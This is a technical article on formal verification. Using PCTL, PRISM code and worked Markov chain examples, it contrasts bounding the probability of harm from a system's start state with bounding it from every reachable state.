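# Bounding the probability of harm from the start state or from every reachable state

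## The two requirements and how they are written

When engineers cannot rule out harm altogether, they state a probabilistic safety bound, which requires that the probability of harm within T steps be at most p. This wording doesn't specify when to start counting the steps. The count can start only when the system starts, or again in every state the system may reach. A system can satisfy the bound from its start state even though the probability of harm from a later state is far above p.

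A controller might have a less than one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm during a run, measured when it is switched on. Nearly all of that risk comes from a single degraded mode, which the controller enters very rarely but in which harm is almost certain. The one-in-a-thousand figure is correct at the start, but it greatly understates the risk to anyone near the machine once the mode sets in. The *initial-state bound* applies a one-in-a-thousand limit to the start state alone, so this controller meets it. The *every-reachable-state bound* applies the same limit to each state the system can reach before harm has occurred, including the degraded mode, so the controller fails it.

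The standard notation for both requirements is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994 and researchers have since proposed for the safety specifications of AI systems. Writing the requirements out in PCTL is useful because the obvious formula for the every-reachable-state bound expresses a different requirement.

### Markov chains and T-step risk

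A Markov chain models a system that moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A path is a sequence of states that the chain can pass through, and the probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a three-state example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. State s0 always leads to s1. From s1 the chain returns to s0 with probability 0.7 and goes to s2 with probability 0.3. From s2 it returns to s0 or stays in s2, with probability 0.5 each. The path s0, s1, s2, s0 therefore has probability 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

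A state is reachable if some finite path of positive probability, however small, leads to it from the start state. The every-reachable-state bound is so demanding because it must hold from a state that the chain enters once in a trillion runs as well as from one that it enters every time.

Now mark some of the states as harm. The T-step risk of a state s, written r_T(s), is the probability that a path from s hits a harm state within T steps. A short recursion gives it. If s is itself a harm state, r_T(s) = 1 for every T. If s is not a harm state, r_0(s) = 0, and for T ≥ 1

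r_T(s) = Σ Pr(s → s′) · r_{T−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ that the next step may lead to. In words, the risk over T steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the risk over the T − 1 steps that remain. With s0 as the start state, the initial-state bound is r_T(s0) ≤ p. The every-reachable-state bound is r_T(s) ≤ p for every state s that the chain can reach before harm has occurred.

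### The two formulas

PCTL separates statements about paths from statements about states. F≤T harm is true of a path that starts in a harm state or reaches one within T steps. G φ, read "always φ", is true of a path if φ holds at every state along it. Both are defined using an "until" operator. The formula φ1 U φ2 is true of a path if φ2 holds at some state and φ1 holds at every state before that state. F≤T harm is short for true U≤T harm, and G φ means that ¬φ never holds.

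The P operator turns a statement about paths into a statement about a state. By the definition in PRISM's *Property Specification*, the manual page of a program that checks such formulas automatically, a P formula is true in a state if the paths from there have the bracketed property with a probability that meets the bound. So P≤p[F≤T harm] is true in s exactly when r_T(s) ≤ p. The initial-state bound is this formula, evaluated in s0:

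P≤p[F≤T harm]

Because a P formula is a statement about a state, it can stand inside a path formula, and so inside another P. Forejt and colleagues list a case-study example, ¬oper → P≥1[F(P>0.99[G≤100 oper])]. It means that a system that is out of operation will, with probability one, get to a state from which it has a better than 99% chance of running for 100 time units. For the every-reachable-state bound, the natural attempt is to put the initial-state formula inside "always":

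P≥1[G(P≤p[F≤T harm])]

That is, with probability one, every state along the path has T-step risk at most p. The T-step horizon starts again at each state, however long the system has already run.

Requiring "always φ" with probability one, written P≥1[G φ], is equivalent to requiring φ in every reachable state, as Katoen (2018) proves in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. If φ fails in some reachable state, a finite path of positive probability leads to that state, and every continuation of that path violates G φ. The probability of a violation is then at least the probability of the finite path, so P≥1[G φ] is false. If φ holds in every reachable state, no path violates G φ. Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues (2008), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL*, accordingly read a nested formula of the same form, G=1(a ⇒ F≥0.2 b), as a claim about each reachable state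 that satisfies a. The argument does not carry over to "eventually". A chain that at each step either stays in s or moves to a, with fixed positive probabilities, reaches a with probability one, even though it has a path that stays in s forever.

The outer bound must be exactly one for the limit to apply to every reachable state. If it were P≥0.999, the formula could hold even if some reachable states exceeded the limit, as long as the probability of ever entering one was at most 0.001.

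### Why the nested formula needs repair

Read literally, P≥1[G(P≤p[F≤T harm])] is far too strong to permit a small risk, because for any p below 1 it holds exactly when harm is unreachable. A path that starts in a harm state has already reached harm at step zero, so the risk there is 1 and the inner formula is false. If a harm state is reachable, "always" fails with positive probability and the whole formula is false. If no harm state is reachable, every risk is zero and the formula is true. A specification with p = 0.5 and T = 1 therefore rejects the same systems as one with p = 0.000001 and T = 1,000,000.

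One repair exempts the harm states from the limit:

P≥1[G(harm ∨ P≤p[F≤T harm])]

This *guarded form* requires every reachable state either to be a harm state or to have T-step risk at most p. Another repair stops at the first harm, by means of the "weak until" operator W. A path satisfies a W b if a holds until b does, or if a simply holds for ever:

P≥1[(P≤p[F≤T harm]) W harm]

The guarded form and the weak-until form can differ only in what they require after harm has occurred. Suppose a warehouse robot hits a shelf on its next step with probability 0.001 and otherwise parks for good. After a collision it drives on with a bent wheel and has another collision with probability 0.5 at each step. With T = 1 and p = 0.01, the weak-until form is true because the robot's risk before any collision is at most 0.001. The guarded form is false because the bent-wheel state is reachable, is not itself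 a collision, and has risk 0.5. The choice between the two forms depends on whether collisions after the first matter to the engineer.

The two forms agree if harm is absorbing, meaning that the chain never leaves a harm state once it is in one. A modeller can always make harm absorbing by replacing the exits from each harm state with a loop back to the same state. This does not change any r_T(s), because the first visit to a harm state already decides whether F≤T harm is true. If harm is not absorbing, the weak-until form is the one that matches the every-reachable-state bound defined above, because it concerns only the states that the chain can reach before harm.

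Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, give a duality between U and W that makes the weak-until form easier to test. By that duality it is equivalent to

P≤0[(¬harm ∧ P≤p[F≤T harm]) U (¬harm ∧ ¬P≤p[F≤T harm])]

In words, there is zero probability of reaching a non-harm state above the limit by passing through non-harm states within it. A single finite path to such a state refutes the bound.

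Checking the every-reachable-state bound as well takes a computer little extra work. The standard algorithm that Forejt and colleagues describe evaluates a formula from the inside out. It finds the set of states in which the inner P formula is true, then treats membership of that set as a label when it evaluates the outer one. The recursion for r_T computes the risk of every state, including the start, so an analyst who has used it to check the initial-state bound only has to search the chain for a reachable state whose risk is above the limit.

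### The implication runs one way

The guarded form implies the initial-state bound if the start state s0 is not a harm state. "Always" covers the first state of the path, so either harm or P≤p[F≤T harm] is true in s0. Since harm is false there, P≤p[F≤T harm] must be true, which is the initial-state bound. The same argument works for the weak-until form. The condition on s0 is needed because a system that starts in an absorbing harm state satisfies the guarded form trivially, even though its risk at the start is 1.

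The converse fails, as the controller with the degraded mode shows. To see how much room the initial-state bound leaves, let q_k(s) be the probability that the chain is in the non-harm state s after k steps without having hit harm on the way. Then, for k ≤ T,

r_T(s0) ≥ q_k(s) · r_{T−k}(s),

since one way of coming to harm within T steps is to go to s in k steps and to come to harm from there in the steps that remain. The initial-state bound puts a ceiling on the product. If q_k(s) is no larger than p, the inequality is compatible with any risk in s up to and including certainty. A state that the chain cannot reach within T steps does not enter into r_T(s0) at all, and the initial-state bound leaves its risk entirely free.

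### When the system includes choices

In many systems an operator, a controller or an unknown environment makes choices, which a plain Markov chain cannot represent. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds these choices to a Markov chain. In each state, someone or something picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy is the rule for picking actions. It may depend on only the present state or on the whole history, and is also called an adversary, a scheduler or a strategy.

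In the running example of Forejt and colleagues, a system has to complete a task. After a start-up step, it chooses between two procedures. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. If failure is the harm, the risk at the start depends on the policy, so it is not clear what P≤p[F≤T harm] should mean there.

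PCTL requires the bound to hold for every way of making the choices. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, extended the checking algorithms to models of this kind and kept the running time polynomial in the size of the system. Checking an upper bound on harm requires the largest probability of harm under any policy, so the recursion for r_T now computes the weighted sum for every available action at each state and keeps the largest. In the task example, the largest probability of failure within two steps of the start is 0.5, which occurs if the system starts up and then takes the risky procedure. P≤0.4[F≤2 harm] is therefore false at the start, even though a policy that always takes the safe procedure never fails. To express that *some* policy keeps the risk within p, one writes ¬P>p[F≤T harm], which works for simple formulas like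 this one.

In a nested formula, the inner P ranges over all policies again, regardless of which policy led to the current state. On an MDP, the guarded form therefore requires that no policy can push the risk above p from any state that some policy can reach. Certifying one particular controller usually requires only that the risk under that controller be at most p in the states it reaches. One can check this by fixing the policy first, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and evaluating the formulas on the chain. The always-safe policy then meets both bounds with p = 0, while the full MDP with T = 2 fails both for every p below 0.5. If the environment also makes choices, fixing the controller leaves a smaller MDP in which P ranges only over the environment's choices.

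### States and histories

In a Markov chain, a bound on the risk from every reachable state also bounds the risk after every history. A history is everything the system has done and observed so far. The next step depends only on the present state, so the risk after any history that ends in state s is r_T(s).

When a policy has memory, the risk at a state can depend on how the system got there. Forejt and colleagues define such a policy for the task example. The first time the system chooses a procedure, it takes the risky one with probability 0.4 and the safe one with probability 0.6; every later time it takes the safe one. The probability of failure at the next step is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on the first occasion and zero on later ones, even though the state is the same. The solution is to treat each history as a state. An MDP and a policy together yield a Markov chain whose states are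 finite histories, and the every-reachable-state bound on that chain again covers everything that can happen. If the policy needs only finitely many memory settings, a finite chain is enough, with each state recording the memory setting, the MDP state and the latest action.

Hidden states cause a related difficulty, because the probability of harm can then depend on earlier readings as well as the latest one. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives the example of a car that can be on dry road, on ice or off the road, with a sensor that reads "icy" both on ice and off the road. After the readings dry, icy, the probability that the car is off the road is 1/10. After dry, icy, icy, it is 13/22. Three state paths fit the longer record, with a total probability of 11/20. The path that ends on ice has probability 9/40, which is 9/22 of the total,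 and the two that end off the road account for the other 13/22. An alarm threshold of 0.25 would trigger an alarm only after the longer record, although both records end in "icy".

The belief is the probability distribution over hidden states, given the history. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) combines it with the risk of each state, which may be, for instance, the probability of a crash within a set number of steps, as PCTL defines it. The risk of an observed history is the average of the state risks, weighted by the belief. Where choices remain open, it is the largest such average over all policies. A requirement on every history keeps this risk at or below p for every sequence of observations that can occur.

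If each hidden state has a definite risk of its own, a bound of p on every reachable hidden state also holds for every history, because the risk after a history is an average of the hidden states' risks, weighted by the belief. The reverse does not hold, because a very dangerous hidden state may never receive enough weight in the belief to lift the average above p. And if the policy acts on what it observes, a hidden state has no definite risk, since two histories can end in the same hidden state and lead to different actions. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) says that a risk defined on states generally cannot be transferred to observations without losing precision. The paper allows for this loss with its notion of a cautious monitor, which may overestimate the risk relative to an ideal monitor but not underestimate it.

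Checking is also harder for histories than for states. On a Markov chain with visible states, a program can check a PCTL formula in polynomial time. Junges and colleagues have a polynomial-time method for computing the risk of a single observed history, even with choices in the model. But van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether any history up to a given length exceeds the limit is strongly NP-hard, and that even approximating the risk of the worst history is intractable in general. An engineer can therefore compute the risk of the current history while the system runs, but may be unable to certify in advance that no history will exceed the limit. Certification may still be feasible for models of moderate size. Van der Maas and Junges's prototype produced alarm rules for hidden Markov models with thousands of states, and these rules are provably correct on 10^22 different histories.

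## A controller with a rare degraded mode

A four-state Markov chain can model the controller. The states are start, a degraded state D, a safe state and a harm state. From start, the chain goes to D with probability 0.001 and to the safe state with probability 0.999. From D, it moves to the harm state with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise stays in D. The safe and harm states are absorbing. The horizon is T = 10 steps and the limit is p = 0.001.

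### Working backwards from the deadline

The recursion for r_T starts at the deadline and works back. With no steps left, only the harm state has any risk. With one step left, the risk in D is 0.2. With two steps left, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and in general r_k(D) = 0.2 + 0.8 · r_{k−1}(D). The solution is r_k(D) = 1 − 0.8^k, where 0.8^k is the chance of surviving k steps in D. The first step takes the system from the start state to D or to safety, so r_k(start) = 0.001 · r_{k−1}(D).

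| Steps left | Risk in D | Risk at start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.00020 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.00036 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.00059 |
| 9 | 0.866 | 0.00083 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.00087 |

Therefore, r_10(start) = 0.001(1 − 0.8^9) ≈ 0.00087 and r_10(D) = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89. The initial-state bound holds with about 13% to spare. The every-reachable-state bound fails because the risk in D is nearly 900 times the limit.

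The two verdicts differ whatever the horizon T. The risk r_T(start) stays below 0.001 because harm can only come through D, and only one run in a thousand goes there. Even with T = 1, the risk in D is 0.2, which is 200 times the limit.

Summing the probabilities of all paths to harm gives the same risk from the start state. *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019) calls a finite path from an initial state to a failure a "danger path", and evaluates a safety property by summing the probabilities of all such paths. In the controller, a danger path goes from the start state to D, spends k steps there and ends in harm. Its probability is 0.001 × 0.8^(k−1) × 0.2, and the sum over k = 1 to 9 is 0.00087. The risk from D is much higher because paths that begin there lack the factor of 0.001 found in every term of this sum.

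### Checking the nested formula from the inside out

The guarded form of the every-reachable-state bound is, for this chain,

P≥1[G(harm ∨ P≤0.001[F≤10 harm])]

A model checker evaluates it from the inside out, using a procedure that Katoen describes in detail. For the controller, the procedure works as follows.

1. The label "harm" is true in the harm state only.
2. For F≤10 harm, the checker writes down a vector with a 1 for the harm state and a 0 for every other state, and multiplies it ten times by the matrix of transition probabilities. Each multiplication carries out one step of the recursion for all states at once. The result is 0.00087 for start, 0.893 for D, 0 for the safe state and 1 for the harm state.
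3. The checker compares these numbers with 0.001. The inner P formula is true in start and in the safe state.
4. The "harm ∨" adds the harm state, which leaves D as the only state that fails.
5. The outer "always" must hold with probability one, so the checker only has to search the graph of transitions for a way to a failing state. There is an arrow from start to D, so the whole formula is false in start.

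*On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) uses probabilities to label states in the same way for control problems. A state is "almost safe" if the probability of reaching a safe set from it within a given number of steps is greater than 1 − ε.

The running time is at most proportional to a polynomial in the size of the chain, times the largest step bound in the formula, times the number of operators. Step 2 takes most of that time. It needs T multiplications of a vector by a matrix, each taking about as many operations as the chain has transitions. The controller has six transitions, so ten steps take about 60 operations. A chain with a million states, ten transitions from each and a horizon of 1,000 steps would take about ten billion, which is still practical on an ordinary computer. Squaring the matrix repeatedly would need only about log₂ T multiplications, but Katoen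 points out that this is inefficient because the powers of the matrix have far fewer zeros than the matrix itself.

Nesting makes rounding errors more troublesome. If a state's computed risk is very close to p, a small error can put the state on the wrong side of the limit, which may also make the result of the outer formula wrong. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) handles this by keeping two sets for each inner formula, one containing only states that certainly satisfy it and one containing every state that might. The checker uses both sets to evaluate the enclosing formulas. If both lead to the same answer for the whole formula, the error did not affect that answer. In the controller, D's risk is so far above the limit that no realistic error could change its label.

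### The two properties in PRISM

In the language of the model checker PRISM, the chain looks like this:

```
dtmc

module controller
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 D, 2 safe, 3 harm
  [] s=0 -> 0.001:(s'=1) + 0.999:(s'=2);
  [] s=1 -> 0.2:(s'=3) + 0.8:(s'=1);
  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
```

The following properties cover both requirements, with the result for the controller after each one:

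```
P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ]                          // true
P=? [ F<=10 "harm" ]                               // 0.00087

filter(forall, P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ], !"harm") // false
filter(max, P=? [ F<=10 "harm" ], !"harm")         // 0.893
```

The top two lines concern the initial-state bound, and the bottom two concern the every-reachable-state bound. A filter takes an operation, a property and a set of states. The operation "forall" gives true if the property is true in every state in the set, and "max" gives the property's largest value over the set. If the user leaves out the set, the filter covers all reachable states. That would be a mistake here, because the harm state is reachable and has a risk of 1. Writing !"harm" as the third argument exempts that state, as "harm ∨" does in the guarded form.

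PRISM usually computes a property's value for every state, whichever of these lines the user types, but by default it reports only the value for the initial state. This matches the convention in logic. Katoen and colleagues, for example, define a Markov chain as satisfying a formula if its initial state does. According to PRISM's manual, P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ] is short for the "forall" filter with the set "init", so if a model has several initial states, the bound must hold in all of them. In PRISM, the two requirements therefore differ only in the set of states named at the end of the filter.

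Users can also ask which states cause a failure. Filters can print the risk of every state or pick out the state with the highest risk. An "always" with probability one is the same as an "always" on all paths, so a user can give the guarded condition a name such as "inv" and check A [ G "inv" ], where A means "on all paths". When such a property is false, PRISM produces a path to a state that violates it; for the controller, that path is start, D.

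By default, older versions of PRISM reported whether a property such as P<0.01 [ F "error" ] was true in all states, according to PRISM's list of frequently asked questions. PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* adds that those versions treated numerical properties differently from true-or-false ones. The change log does not record when the default changed, but version 4.0, released in June 2011, is a likely candidate because its listed new features include "enhanced filters" and "new, clearer reporting of results".

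The same line could therefore express either requirement, depending on the version. An old version would check `!"harm" => P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ]` in all states and find it false in D. A current version evaluates it only in start, where it is true. If D has the label "degraded", the property `"degraded" => P<=0.001 [ F<=10 "harm" ]` is true in start simply because start is not degraded, so a current version reports true regardless of the risk in D.

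### How much danger a small starting risk can hide

The initial-state bound limits how often a run can get into serious danger. After k steps, T − k steps remain before the original deadline, so the remaining-horizon risk of a state s reached at that point is r_{T−k}(s). If r_T(start) ≤ p, then the probability that a run ever enters a state whose remaining-horizon risk is at least q is at most p/q.

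The proof looks at the first time this happens. Let harm be absorbing, and let e_k(s) be the probability that a run enters a state with remaining-horizon risk of at least q for the first time after k steps, and that this state is s. These events exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to the total probability of ever entering such a state, which we can call E. From s, the run comes to harm before the deadline with probability r_{T−k}(s), because the future depends only on the present state. Every run that comes to harm has a first entry of this kind, at the latest when it gets to the harm state, where the risk is 1. Therefore

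r_T(start) = Σ e_k(s) · r_{T−k}(s) ≥ q · Σ e_k(s) = q · E,

where the sums run over all k from 0 to T and all states s. Since r_T(start) ≤ p, dividing by q gives E ≤ p/q.

With p = 0.001, at most one run in 500 can ever enter a state where the risk of harm is 0.5. At most one in 100 can enter a state with a risk of 0.1, and at most one in ten a state with a risk of 0.01, which is still ten times the limit. The result gives no constraint when q = p, and a system can satisfy the initial-state bound even if almost every run passes through states slightly above the limit.

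The limit p/q cannot be improved in general. For any p and q with p ≤ q, a chain can go from the start to a state X with probability p/q, and otherwise to safety. From X, harm occurs at the next step with probability q, and otherwise the chain goes to safety. The two-step risk from the start is then exactly p, so the chance of entering X equals the limit. The controller also reaches the limit when p is its actual starting risk, 0.000866. After one step, the remaining-horizon risk in D is 0.866, so the limit is 0.000866 / 0.866 = 0.001, which is exactly the probability that the controller enters D.

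The result does not cover a fresh horizon, which extends T steps from the current moment. A run can enter a dangerous state just before the original deadline. This is a second reason the bounds differ in machines that run for much longer than T steps.

The p/q limit has a more general form in probability theory. Let R_k be the remaining-horizon risk after k steps. By the recursion, the average of R_{k+1}, given everything that has happened so far, is R_k. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Lecture notes from MIT give the example of an expectation that is revised as new information arrives. In 1939 Jean Ville proved an inequality for non-negative martingales, and for supermartingales, whose average next value may also be lower than the present one. If such a sequence starts with an average of at most p, the probability that it ever reaches q is at most p/q. *Randomized and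 Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) explains that this is stronger than Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit only for one fixed time. The proof in *SCARCE* (2026) also stops the sequence at its first crossing. Because the martingale version doesn't refer to states, it also holds when the risk depends on the whole history or on a belief.

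The limit also covers near misses, meaning runs that get into danger and end without harm. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, study how often the probability of an event climbs to a high value although the event never happens. If the probability starts at p₀ and changes continuously, then among the runs in which the event does not happen, the share that reached x or more is exactly

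(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) · ((1 − x) / x).

If the probability changes in steps, this is an upper limit, because the probability may jump past x or go straight to its final value. For the controller, with p₀ = 0.000866 and x = 0.866, the limit is about 0.000134. This equals the true share of runs ending without harm that have been in D, about one in 7,400.

For systems that are too large for a state-by-state calculation, engineers can apply Ville's inequality to a simpler quantity than the risk itself. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) does this with a function h that scores the safety of a control system's state x. The score has a maximum of B and is negative outside the safe region. If the expected score never falls from one step to the next, then B − h is a non-negative supermartingale, and the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most 1 − h(x₀)/B, where x₀ is the starting state.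 The same formula gives a bound from any other state, but the bound is higher where the score is lower. A system that starts at 99.9% of the maximum score has a bound of 0.001, but if a disturbance later halves the score, the bound from the new state is about 0.5.

### Relaxing the outer threshold

An engineer who finds the every-reachable-state bound too strict can lower the outer threshold. The formula

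P≥0.999[G(harm ∨ P≤0.001[F≤10 harm])]

is true for the controller, because a run enters a state above the limit with probability exactly 0.001. With an outer threshold of 0.9995 it would be false. Like the strict version, the formula implies the initial-state bound, because start lies on every path.

The p/q limit shows which relaxed formulas come for free with a starting bound. The neatest case is the one without a deadline, where fresh and remaining horizons are the same. If P≤p[F harm] is true at the start, then so is

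P≥1−p/q[G(harm ∨ P<q[F harm])].

If a system's total risk is at most 0.001, it therefore has a probability of at least 0.99 of visiting only states with a risk below 0.1 before any harm occurs. A relaxed formula adds to the starting bound only if it is stricter than this guarantee.

*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds policies for a class of nested formulas, including ones with an outer threshold below one. In one example, the formula requires that, with probability at least 7/12, the system stays in states from which it avoids harm with probability at least 7/12. The policy that is safest from the start avoids harm with probability 3/4, but it fails the formula because only 1/2 of its runs stay in such states throughout. Another policy raises that share to 2/3 and satisfies the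 formula.

Ohlmann and colleagues also apply the algorithm to a simulated robot that must reach a goal across ground that gets more slippery towards unsafe edges. The algorithm maximises the probability that the robot stays in states from which it has at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding the danger on its way to the goal. They write that this "reduces the bias from starting at a given state" compared with an ordinary formula, since the robot must also avoid entering high-risk states later.

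Ohlmann and colleagues prove that some nested formulas have no equivalent without nesting, and two small chains show why this is true of the every-reachable-state bound. In the first chain, the start state leads to a doomed state with probability 0.001 and to safety otherwise, and the doomed state always leads to harm. In the second, the start state always leads to a middle state, which leads to harm with probability 0.001 and to safety otherwise. If "harm" is the only label, both chains produce harm at step two with probability 0.001 and no harm with probability 0.999. A formula without nesting, evaluated at the start, depends only on the probabilities of such label sequences, so it must give the same answer for both chains. But the highest risk before harm is 1 in the first chain and 0.001 in the second. The chains differ in when the outcome becomes settled, which only a nested formula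 can express.

### When the probability of entering the mode is wrong

The controller's risk from the start state is the product of 0.001, the probability of entering D, and 0.866, the probability of coming to harm from there. Suppose the engineers have misjudged the first number and the controller actually enters D with probability 0.05. The ten-step risk at start is then 0.05 × 0.866 ≈ 0.043, which is 43 times the bound. The risk computed for D is still 0.89, because that calculation doesn't use the probability of entering D. For the every-reachable-state bound, all that matters about that probability is whether it is zero.

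A smaller error would also break the initial-state bound, which fails once the probability of entering D exceeds 0.001 / 0.866 ≈ 0.00116, only 16% more than the estimate. But the bound is very robust to errors about D itself, because the starting risk would be no more than 0.001 even if harm were certain there.

The risk in D is also much easier to measure than the probability of entering D. If engineers put the controller into D a hundred times on a test bench, they will know the risk there to within several percentage points. To show by testing alone that the probability of entering D is 0.001 and not 0.00116, they would need more than 100,000 runs from the start state, under conditions that match real use. If they cannot do that, they can give PRISM intervals instead of exact transition probabilities, and it will compute the smallest and largest risk that the intervals allow. With an interval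 from 0.001 to 0.05 for entering D, the risk from the start state lies between 0.00087 and 0.043, while the risk in D stays at 0.89.

Operators can also use the p/q limit to test a starting bound in the field without waiting for harm to occur. If the starting risk is at most 0.001 and the risk in D is correct, at most 0.116% of runs can enter D at the first step. The chance that three or more of the first hundred runs do so is then less than one in 4,000. If the true probability of entering D at the first step is 0.05, operators should expect about five such runs in the first hundred.

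Pipping-Gamón and Wyner run a test of this kind on the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes during American football and basketball games. For each game, they take the highest win probability the eventual loser reached and calculate how extreme that peak would be if the published probabilities were right. No more than about 10% of games should then fall into the most extreme tenth. In 1,832 football games the share was 8.6%, and they found no clear problem. In 8,261 basketball games it was 13.1%, and they conclude that the published probabilities do not behave as correct ones would. They suggest overconfident or overly reactive updating as an explanation, though flaws in how the published series was produced could also be responsible. The same check could be applied to a display of the current risk in a machine.

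### The case for the initial-state bound

The starting risk is the standard quantity in safety analysis, even though it depends on the upstream probabilities. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010), for example, uses PCTL and model checkers such as PRISM to compute the overall probability of a hazard from the initial state. The starting risk is standard because it weights each bad state by how likely the system is to enter it. Multiplying it by the number of runs gives the expected number that end in harm.

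The start-state bound is therefore the right basis for choosing between whole designs before deployment. Compare the controller with a rival that has no degraded mode but has a 0.0005 risk of harm at every step. The rival's ten-step risk is 1 − 0.9995^10 ≈ 0.0050, both at the start and in every later state before harm. In a million runs of ten steps, the rival causes harm about 4,990 times and the controller about 870 times. Yet with a limit of p = 0.005, only the rival meets the every-reachable-state bound. Someone who chose by that bound alone would accept more than five times as many accidents to avoid a degraded mode that one run in a thousand enters.

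Making the controller meet the stricter bound could also be very expensive. For the ten-step risk in D to be at most 0.001, the risk per step there would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.0001, a factor of 2,000. An automatic shutdown that took one step to act would not be enough, because the first step in D already carries a risk of 0.2. The alternative is to make D unreachable, because the bound applies however rarely the controller enters D.

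The every-reachable-state bound is also sensitive to how finely the engineers model the system. Suppose they add a state, "impact unavoidable", to the rival design's model, and the system passes through it one step before each accident. The machine is unchanged, and so is the starting risk if the horizon is one step longer. But the new state is reachable and is not itself harm, and the probability of harm from it is 1, so the rival now fails the every-reachable-state bound for every p below 1. Almost any physical system has moments like this, such as the last half-second before a car hits a wall. Engineers who use the bound therefore have to decide which states it should cover, or allow looser limits in degraded states, as the rules for airliners do.

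## A machine that runs far longer than the horizon

The two bounds give different results for the controller because its degraded mode is rare. They can also give different results for a machine whose behaviour involves no chance. Suppose a pump has a seal that always bursts on the 101st step, and an engineer certifies the pump with a horizon of T = 100 steps. The model is a Markov chain with a single path, from s0 through s1, s2 and so on to s101, the harm state. From s0, harm within 100 steps is impossible, so r_100(s0) = 0 and the initial-state bound holds even with p = 0. One step later the pump is in s1, harm is 100 steps away, and r_100(s1) = 1. The every-reachable-state bound therefore fails for every p below 1.

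The p/q limit covers only the time up to the original deadline, so it doesn't help here, and every run of the pump enters s1. A horizon of 101 steps would include this seal's burst but miss a burst on step 102. The nested formula catches both, because its inner F≤T counts T steps from whatever state the pump is in.

### Counting only to the original deadline

An intermediate requirement separates the effect of the clock from the effect of rare states. The *remaining-horizon bound* checks every state, as the nested formula does, but never looks past step T. For every k from 0 to T, it requires

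r_{T−k}(s) ≤ p

in every non-harm state s that the chain can be in after k steps without having hit harm. With k = 0 this is the initial-state bound. The every-reachable-state bound implies it, since r_{T−k}(s) is never larger than r_T(s). The pump passes with p = 0, because after k steps the burst is 101 − k steps away and only 100 − k steps count. The controller fails, because after one step it may be in D with nine steps left and a risk of 0.866.

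| Requirement | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state bound: r_T(s0) ≤ p | Harm by step T in more than a share p of runs | A rare state with near-certain harm; certain harm at step T + 1 |
| Remaining-horizon bound: r_{T−k}(s) ≤ p after every k ≤ T steps | Also any state from which harm by step T is likelier than p | Certain harm at step T + 1 |
| Every-reachable-state bound: r_T(s) ≤ p in every state before harm | Also any later state from which harm in the next T steps is likelier than p | Risk that builds up over many horizons |

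PCTL has no direct way to write a deadline that gets closer as the run goes on, because the time bound in F≤t is a fixed number. PRISM accepts an expression as a time bound only if it is constant. One way round this is to add a step counter to the state and stop the chain when the counter reaches T. For the controller, this gives:

```
dtmc
const int T = 10;

module controller
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 D, 2 safe, 3 harm
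  c : [0..T] init 0;  // steps taken
  [] c<T & s=0 -> 0.001:(s'=1)&(c'=c+1) + 0.999:(s'=2)&(c'=c+1);
  [] c<T & s=1 -> 0.2:(s'=3)&(c'=c+1) + 0.8:(c'=c+1);
  [] c=T | s>1 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;

filter(max, P=? [ F "harm" ], !"harm")  // 0.866
```

The last line belongs in the properties file. It needs no time bound because nothing can happen after step T in this model. The answer is 0.866, compared with 0.893 for the fresh horizon.

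The other way is to leave the chain alone and write one formula for each step. PRISM's F=k refers to the single instant k, so if harm is absorbing, the remaining-horizon bound is the conjunction, for k from 0 to T − 1, of

P>=1 [ F=k ("harm" | P<=p [ F<=(T-k) "harm" ]) ]

The counter can multiply the number of states by up to T + 1, while the conjunction needs T formulas. Finding the risks requires no extra computation, since the recursion for r_T already computes every r_{T−k}.

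*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) uses the same device for control systems that move continuously under random noise, adding the length of the look-ahead to the state. That length stays constant for a fresh horizon and shrinks by the time elapsed for a remaining one. The names for these horizons are not standard, so readers need to check which is meant. In this paper, a "receding" horizon ends at the original deadline, whereas many control engineers use the word for a window that moves forward with the system.

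Their controller keeps the probability of staying safe over the look-ahead, averaged over the states the system may be in, at 1 − ε or more at every moment. The average can hide a few states where harm is nearly certain, as the controller's starting risk hides D.

A remaining horizon suits a machine that stops at step T, such as a drone that lands and gets a new battery after every flight. If the pump always got a new seal after 100 steps, the burst would never happen. But a pump that stays in service keeps running on the same seal after step 100, where the certificate's horizon ends.

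The remaining-horizon bound can be hard to meet even for a machine that stops on time. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) studies controllers that make a new plan at every step of a mission. After a run of bad luck, such a controller might have no plan that meets the original safety target.

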